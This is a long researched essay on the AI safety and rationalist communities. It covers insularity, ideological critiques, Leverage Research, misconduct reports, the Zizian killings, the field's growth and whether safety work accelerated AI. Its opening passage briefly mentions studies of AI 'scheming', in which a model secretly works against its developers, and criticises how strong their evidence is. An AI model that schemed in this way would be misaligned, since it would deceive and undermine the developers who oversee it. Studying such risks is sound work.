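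But researchers who skip outside review can miss what others already know. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, kept reinventing existing methods. A group that included researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute raised a more serious concern about studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers. They compared some of these studies to 1970s experiments that tried to teach apes sign language, in which researchers who badly wanted the apes to talk read too much into their gestures. The group thought scheming was a real risk, so they wanted stronger evidence and more careful claims.

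A small, like-minded group is bad at catching errors even if all its members are clever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reader of a paper has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. If five readers miss things independently, all five will miss the flaw about 0.2% of the time. If they share the assumption that hides it, all five will miss it 30% of the time, the same as a single reader.

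Money and personal ties make independence harder. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has hired from the leading AI companies and from organisations tied to effective altruism. The founder of its parent organisation later took a senior government post in AI safety and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism of the network came from a publication within it.

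One reply is that universities had little place for the subject, which is largely true of the early years. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics thought of alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". But the field caused some of the distance itself. In 2013, senior researchers told MIRI that its work was too informal or unclear to be worth the effort. Academic suspicion also explains how the field started better than why it stayed apart, since Saphra now describes safety as a "super, super hot topic" among students.

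Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy.

Defenders also point out, correctly, that the forums published harsh criticism of themselves. Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute is the best-known case. Krueger posted his own complaints on LessWrong, including that established researchers sometimes conclude its members are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and feel very sure. The deletion of Roko's post in 2010 was an exception to a fairly open record. But a forum can publish critics without giving them much influence. To join the Alignment Forum, people must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is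 not enough.

There is better evidence, at least for recent years, that outside review has grown. The paper about apes is one example. Another is the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in full in January 2025. About 100 experts worked on it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a panel nominated by 30 countries. These reviewers' reputations do not depend on LessWrong. But they came after the community had spent two decades choosing its questions, so their work cannot show that nothing went wrong earlier.

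Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the movement also suffered politically because a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.

### The charge of ideology

The same issue of *First Monday* carried a more hostile paper, by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres grouped it with transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism under the acronym TESCREAL. They coined the word while Torres was putting together a series about modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

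Gebru and Torres argued that nobody could properly test AGI for safety because it is supposed to do almost anything, whereas engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner because they know what it is for. They also asked why so many people want to build AGI, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their answer as a history of the AGI goal. They argued that the ambition comes from a tradition of trying to improve or transcend humanity, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They believed that its prejudices survive in the movement, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing. They wanted researchers to build systems for definite tasks instead.

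Critics have a historical basis for connecting the early AI safety community with racist ideas. Many of the people who later worried about AI had been on the Extropians mailing list. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the list in 1996, which used a racist slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

Drawing a conclusion about AI risk from these links is much harder. An argument can be sound even if some of the people who developed it held repugnant views. The worry is also older than the movement. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. The acronym also groups together people with opposing goals, since some transhumanists want AGI quickly and MIRI now wants governments to stop it.

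Gebru and Torres's point about testing does not depend on the history. Yudkowsky would agree that nobody knows how to make sure an AGI is safe, and that companies should therefore not build one. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AGI is realistic and which harms deserve attention first.

Wang's version of the criticism is milder and more useful. He compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which covered discrimination and other everyday harms, with a 2024 California bill aimed at preventing mass casualties and very costly incidents. A model could pass either test and fail the other. People who speak of risks to "humanity" can also overlook the people being hurt now. Kamala Harris, then vice president, made this point at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain when she asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her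 with explicit deepfakes. Governments can work on both kinds of harm, but the people who define "safety" strongly influence which comes first.

### Leverage Research and the fear of losing the world

Leverage Research, which organised the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit, was one of the most closed groups connected to the community. It studied psychology and had very ambitious plans for improving the world, in which AI was only one concern. Many of its members lived together. The original organisation broke up in 2019.

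In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published a long account of her time there. She described intense sessions in which trainers, who sometimes also had power over members' work, examined members' thoughts and motives. Some members came to believe that others could damage their minds through a kind of psychological contagion, which they discussed in terms of "demons". She said the experience left her with symptoms of trauma, and that an agreement about sharing information discouraged people from speaking afterwards.

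Curzi's account is one person's testimony, though other former members confirmed parts of it. Geoff Anders, who led Leverage, publicly expressed sympathy for people who had been harmed. Leverage also arranged an inquiry, which was therefore not independent. It concluded that a small number of members had very bad experiences and that most did not, which is compatible with Curzi's account.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, responded on LessWrong with an account of MIRI and CFAR. She described her 2017 psychotic episode and thought that secrecy and constant talk of AI ending the world had contributed to the distress around her. In hundreds of comments, some readers recognised what she described, while others disputed the comparison with Leverage or blamed particular people outside MIRI. Nobody can establish the cause of one person's psychosis from a forum thread, but a sincere belief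 in imminent extinction plausibly makes it harder to rest, or to decide that a job is not worth the strain.

### Reports of sexual misconduct

In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in *TIME* that seven women connected to effective altruism had experienced misconduct, from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Bloomberg published similar accounts from the Bay Area's rationality community the next month. Several women said older, influential men had mixed professional help with sexual advances, or had pressed them to join polyamorous relationships.

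Most of these accounts remain allegations untested in court, and some of the women were anonymous. One incident is better established because a trustee of Effective Ventures, the British charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, confirmed that he was one of the men in the *TIME* article and resigned from the charity's board.

The articles could not show whether misconduct was more common in these communities than in other settings, such as universities or technology companies. That comparison would require asking a representative sample of each the same questions. The articles do show why misconduct could be hard to report. The man a woman complained about might be her landlord's friend or an adviser to her funder. Men also heavily outnumbered women, so a woman new to the community might have few other women to ask about him.

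### The Zizians

Six people have died in violence involving a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its leader. *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) describes the group as an offshoot of the Bay Area's rationality community. Its members appear to share radical views about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

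The group had fallen out with the community well before the deaths. In 2019 LaSota and three others protested at a CFAR retreat in California, wearing masks and blocking the entrance. The authorities allege that LaSota later faked her death to avoid the resulting charges. Her lawyers say that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

The deaths came in four incidents. In November 2022 Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, was badly wounded in an attack. He shot two people he said were attacking him, killing Emma Borhanian, a member of the group. On New Year's Eve Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind, then 82, was killed in January 2025. Three days later a traffic stop in Vermont led to a gunfight that killed David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, another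 member of the group.

WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven members were in jail awaiting trial in early 2026. The table adds later news from Keays, the Associated Press' *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out* (2026), and Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

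| Defendant | Main allegation | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdered Maland | Pleaded not guilty; no trial date by late July 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | Murdered her parents | Prosecutors brought charges in June 2026; she had denied involvement |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murdered Lind | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Took part in the 2022 attack on Lind | Repeated postponements; Dao's lawyer reported competency hearings in February 2026 |
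| Ziz LaSota | Had guns while a fugitive | Preparing to represent herself in November 2026 |
| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing offences in Maryland | Pending in June 2026; Blank on bail since February |

Youngblut could face execution if a jury convicts her. *Dispute over evidence preservation heats up in border agent’s killing* (Keays, 2026) reports that her lawyers were asking the court to make officers preserve the phones they used around the time of the shooting. Prosecutors called the request impractical and invasive.

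The evidence in the Pennsylvania case is circumstantial. The district attorney said there was no "smoking gun", and that he was certain Zajko had been in the house but did not know who had helped her. She had suggested her father might have killed her mother and then himself, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. In California, prosecutors allege Snyder killed Lind to stop him from testifying about the earlier attack, as Hopkins reported for the news site Open Vallejo.

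LaSota's charges in these reports do not include murder. Her lawyer asked for a mental competency assessment in March 2026 and told the court she could not follow the proceedings, according to CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026). At the same hearing, she said she wanted to represent herself. Prosecutors have not proved that she led the group or directed any killing.

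Seven defendants are a small fraction of the thousands of people who read LessWrong and its related blogs, and most of those readers had never met any of them. The case is therefore very weak evidence of how the forums affect ordinary readers. It may be better evidence of what can happen when a few people break away, live together and stop listening to anyone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *From NASA intern to national fugitive* (2025) traces Zajko's path into the group through online chatrooms. She had been an ambitious student who said she wanted to help people live healthier lives.

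### What raises the risk, and what organisers tried

Leverage and the Zizians did very different things, but members of both relied on one small group for company, often for a home and, at Leverage, for work. Leaving such a group can mean losing friends, housemates and sometimes a job all at once, so members will put up with much more before leaving than they would in an ordinary job. The close ties that had helped people follow through on their commitment to AI risk could also keep them in a bad situation.

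Belief in enormous stakes adds to this. If a project might save humanity, a member may feel selfish for mentioning exhaustion, and others may protect a talented man who mistreats people because his work seems too important to lose. Secrecy makes this worse because members can't check their impressions with outsiders. When the doubters leave, nobody remains to tell the others that an idea is mad. Many Berkeley group houses had some of these features without anything terrible happening. Nobody has counted how many went wrong, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

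Many of the problems were known locally long before they became public. In September 2021 an anonymous LessWrong post set out "common knowledge" about Leverage because newcomers did not have it. Rationalists had also put up a website warning people about LaSota's circle well before the 2025 killings. Private warnings protect well-connected people, who need them least. Making the warnings public helps newcomers too, but it can also spread false accusations.

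Formal complaints procedures had mixed results. CFAR relied on a panel of its alumni to handle disputes, and the panel failed to exclude a man whose former partners later accused him of abuse. In 2018, after the former partners had published their accounts, CFAR banned him, admitted mistakes and stopped using the panel. The Centre for Effective Altruism had a community health team that took complaints and could keep people out of events. But according to the charity, a member of this team had known about the trustee's behaviour since 2021, long before the full board did.

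In both cases people were judging members of their own circle. After the trustee resigned, Effective Ventures hired an outside law firm to investigate, which was better but expensive. A local meetup could not do that, and its organisers often felt they had no right to exclude anyone. They could more easily name a contact person who was not a friend of the organisers, and encourage newcomers not to depend on the group for both their rent and their social life.

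## Evidence of the effect on AI safety and on AI development

In early 2011 the Singularity Institute had four salaried full-time employees, and hardly anyone else had a paid job working on AI risk. By 2025 more than a thousand people did. This is roughly what the early community had hoped for, but AI became much more powerful over the same years, and some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

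### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people were working on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the total had grown by about 40% a year. He used an AI search tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time-equivalent staff each had working on safety. Only three of the technical groups on his list existed in 2010: the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind, which opened that year.

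McAleese also fitted a curve to the number of staff in the technical field, which shows growth of 21% a year from 2010. This estimate is probably too low. His list has only one staff figure per organisation, so the curve seems to count the oldest groups at their later size from the start, with DeepMind counted as 30 safety researchers from the year it opened. If ten people were working on the problem full time in 2010, the field would have had to grow by about 32% a year to reach the 620 on his list.

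The count has errors in both directions. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, but a commenter from the centre thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. An academic pointed out that the count leaves out many people who study AI safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and thought this mattered more than the overcounting. The list came out in September 2025, and funding has grown a lot since then.

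The AI safety field grew slowly until about 2020, and its policy side sped up around 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. A sceptic commenting on *The AI people have been right a lot* saw no clear evidence that the safety movement had improved the course of AI. The sceptic also didn't credit the movement with making the idea of dangerous AI mainstream, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had done that decades earlier. That seems right, but the movement had also built organisations that could already hire people when the public became interested in 2023.

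### How people say they got in

The best evidence on how people entered the field comes from a funder's 2023 survey, reported in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving to bring people into the field, and her team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. The 329 people in the results named the four biggest influences on their careers, without a list to choose from.

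| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 3% |
| An online AI safety course | 2% |

LessWrong received only 12 mentions, few for a site with such a large role in the early community, but people who named Yudkowsky's writing had often read it there. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Alexander, the Future of Humanity Institute, and LessWrong with its parent organisation received 82 mentions in total. Between 11% and a quarter of the respondents therefore credited something that came directly from the early community, depending on how much their answers overlapped.

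The indirect influence was probably larger. Many of the university groups were effective altruist groups, and effective altruists had taken up AI risk partly because so many of them came from LessWrong. The forum might have strongly influenced a student who joined such a group in 2020, even if the student had never read it, but a survey of this kind can't measure that influence.

The sample was also far from random. Some respondents worked for organisations that recruit people, and they knew that the funder asking the questions had paid for many of the programmes they might name. Of all respondents, 60% named something Bergal's team was funding. She warns about these problems and adds that the answers mostly reflect the years from 2020 to 2022. More people now come to AI safety directly instead of through effective altruism.

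The published table has no separate row for friends, though respondents could name them. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a smaller set of interviews, found that every researcher was familiar with effective altruism or the rationality community, and most were active in at least one. Three named *Superintelligence* as especially important to their decision. Recruiting interviewees through these communities would produce the same result, so the interviews provide little evidence about researchers who came by other routes.

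### Four careers

Bergal also asked people whose work she admired how they had come to do it. Neel Nanda, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and discovered LessWrong through it. He went to a summer camp on rationality and then made friends in Cambridge's effective altruism group. He still expected to go into finance, and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". On a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try it without being sure, and then put him in touch with people who did it for a living. He almost accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but did three internships in AI safety instead and then joined Anthropic.

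Ryan Kidd read the same novel and forum at school, but he did not expect AGI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. He was doing a doctorate in physics in Queensland and helping to run the university's effective altruism group. After two research organisations turned him down, he got a place in the pilot of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, and sent one of its organisers a document explaining how he would improve it. He has helped lead MATS since late 2022. He ranks his university group as his most important influence and the novel fourth.

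Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, but worried about money and a stable career until a grant in 2022 left him with "no excuse anymore". He went through MATS the next year and says Apollo Research, which he founded, would not exist without it.

Adam Kaufman, who works at the non-profit Redwood Research, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. He joined a reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there, and became more worried as language models improved. He thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation in a hot tub at one of the group's retreats.

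These accounts fit the earlier pattern, in which reading gets people interested and other people get them to act. But Bergal chose people who had succeeded, and says she partly cherry-picked them. Her collection would therefore leave out someone who read the same novel and went to the same camp but then took the job at Jane Street.

It is even harder to tell what these people would have done otherwise. Catherine Brewer, who also works at Coefficient Giving, guessed that her friends at Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. A group that speeds up ten people by six months each adds five years of work. A group that persuades one person who would never have joined, and who then works in the field for 30 years, adds 30 years of work, even though only a tenth as many people would credit it.

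### Other young fields

Comparing AI safety with other fields avoids relying on its members' memories. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at several fields for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how to build up research on AI risk. He found that people had already tried most of the obvious methods of building a field, often successfully. These included workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres for academic subjects, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for advocacy. The AI risk community had used nearly all of these methods by 2015.

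Bioethics is Muehlhauser's most thorough case. New medical technology and several scandals raised ethical questions in the 1960s that American doctors' organisations mostly did not address. Philosophers, theologians and others worked on them instead, with money from foundations. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million, spent by the end of the 1970s, played a major part in transforming medical ethics. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in the subject, but 84% of schools did by 1984.

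In Europe, doctors faced much the same technologies but kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists had less influence. This suggests that a small group can take over a subject when the obvious experts neglect it. AI researchers mostly neglected the dangers of superintelligence before 2015, so the early AI safety community had a similar opportunity.

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom, grew very slowly. Their supporters sought publicity before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to keep them out. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The Singularity Institute made some of the same mistakes, yet its field grew. One explanation is that AI kept improving, whereas nobody has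 revived a frozen person. Muehlhauser thought cryonics and nanotechnology might have failed simply because their claims were doubtful.

Outside events also contributed to some of the successes. Free-market economists spent decades developing their ideas before the economic troubles of the 1970s discredited their rivals. Those ideas also suited large companies and rich people, who paid to spread them. The release of ChatGPT was a similar outside event for AI safety, but AI safety's supporters usually can't promise companies higher profits.

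In the American conservative legal movement, a critical report in 1980 persuaded donors to stop paying for short-term court work and invest in ideas and young lawyers. One fellowship programme put 33 economics students through law school, and 16 of them got academic posts. These figures are better evidence than a collection of success stories because they include the 17 who didn't get academic posts, although some of the 16 might have become academics without the fellowship.

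Muehlhauser said his impressions of the fields other than bioethics were especially likely to be mistaken, because he had looked at them quickly. He also picked cases partly because they had good histories, and people rarely write histories of fields that never grew. To find out how often the obvious methods work, someone would have to list the fields that funders tried to start, including forgotten ones, and count how many grew.

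### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Some critics think the community mainly achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses people who warn of extinction of doing their best to accelerate AI. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj wonders whether being right about the technology led effective altruists to help build it.

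DeepMind is the clearest case. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reports that Demis Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the August 2010 Singularity Summit because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the summit. According to Business Insider, Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's home he talked about how the bishop and the knight have different strengths but the same value. Thiel met the founders the next day and later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million they raised.

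*Book Review*, a Substack post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Shane Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Few investors took AGI seriously in 2010, so the introduction to Thiel may have mattered a great deal. Thiel was hardly a cautious backer, having told the previous year's Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long.

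Hassabis's ambition predated the Summit. In 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player, and he spent years preparing for a career in AI. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same history, says that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 and that a shortage of money led DeepMind to sell itself to Google. Tallinn joined only in later funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, according to a correction on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently by Tallinn himself, although he is sometimes named as an early funder. The Summit may have determined whether DeepMind got started in 2010, but it is much less likely to have determined whether anyone built powerful AI, because other researchers were already working on neural networks and computers were getting cheaper.

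OpenAI's founders worried openly about AI risk, and one of them, Musk, had funded safety research earlier in 2015. Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Sam Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start the company. Altman was there, so his account carries some weight, but it also makes Yudkowsky, one of his harshest critics, partly responsible for OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy's later grant to OpenAI is another link. *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* quotes a speaker who defended the grant, arguing that it bought a role in the company's early decisions. The speaker accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought that without OpenAI a less careful company would probably be doing similar work.

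Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) makes a more detailed accusation about what safety researchers did at AI companies. Ngo had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, who had been on LessWrong since 2010 and attended MIRI's first workshop, helped develop it at OpenAI with other safety researchers. They hoped it would be a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people.

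This kind of training also made language models much more useful, and ChatGPT relied on it. ChatGPT also took much of its code from WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several safety researchers had worked on WebGPT, apparently because they hoped that a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and persuaded it to take language models seriously.

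Christiano replies that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo points to an OpenAI result in which people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger. But he accepts that the result may have exaggerated the smaller model's advantage, because that model had learned from the preferences of people like those judging it.

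Another defence is that slow progress now can lead to a sudden jump later. If companies neglect an easy improvement while computers keep getting faster, somebody may eventually make it and get a very powerful system all at once. On this view, making the improvement early is safer. Ngo answers that safety researchers have used this argument to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, and that if they speed up everything, nothing is left to slow progress later.

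Researchers also said that someone else would do the work if they did not. Ngo replies that this other person was often a safety researcher at a rival company who gave the same excuse. Each might have been right that refusing alone would change little, but if they had all refused, they could have gained a lot of time. This was a collective action problem of the kind Beckstead had described in 2010, except that it required people to refrain from doing something.

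The evidence probably exaggerates the harm, because work that people decide against leaves few traces. A commenter on Ngo's post recalled that in early 2023 a small research group discussed several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to publish them. The group then had trouble keeping staff and getting funding. Ngo rejects the claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, and he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He complains that people who said they were slowing the danger down often sped it up, and that their colleagues were too reluctant to criticise them.

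Safety researchers probably made useful chatbots arrive sooner, though nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner. The early community deserves only part of the blame for that, as it does for DeepMind, because there were many steps between a forum post and a product. Likewise, it deserves only part of the credit for the safety field. Anyone who credits LessWrong for Christiano's safety research should also hold it partly responsible for his work on chatbots.

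### Whom to recruit now

Interviews with people in the field, published as *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), found no consensus on what the safety movement had got wrong, though a common complaint was that it relied too much on theoretical arguments. The EA Forum user guneyulasturker, who was planning to build a field around the welfare of AI systems, wrote that many people thought AI safety had focused its recruiting too much on researchers. One commenter replied that the field had made a deeper mistake by assuming that capable AI would resemble an animal with its own goals and neglecting safer ways to organise it.

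By McAleese's figures, the ratio of technical to non-technical workers has already fallen, from three to one in 2022 to about 1.2 to one in 2025. But many of the non-technical workers are also researchers, and the count does not show how many people in either group can manage a team or run an organisation. A commenter on Bergal's post said that recruiters were now looking for policy researchers, operations staff and middle managers.

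Bergal wants more people to become recruiters. She argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field for life has almost doubled their impact. She thinks many new hires at places like Apollo Research and METR could do more good by starting or joining organisations that recruit others. Her job is to fund such organisations, so she has seen their results but also has a reason to think well of them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that people who can do this should strongly consider it, but did not know how many can. The argument cannot apply to everyone, because some people have to do the safety work itself.

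Another objection is that newcomers may not have time to become useful. One commenter guessed that half of the people who started on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that people in the field do most of their good by helping others understand the situation, not through research. Bergal said that some university students were doing useful work less than a year after getting involved.

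A reader also objected that people with years of experience in areas like public health or feeding the homeless were under pressure to switch to AI regardless of their skills. Someone involved in recruiting replied that the field needs many kinds of skill, and that two public health doctors they knew were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. But they agreed that switching does not make sense for everyone, and said that the recruiting organisation Kairos had tried to word its decision emails so that some applicants would consider other options.
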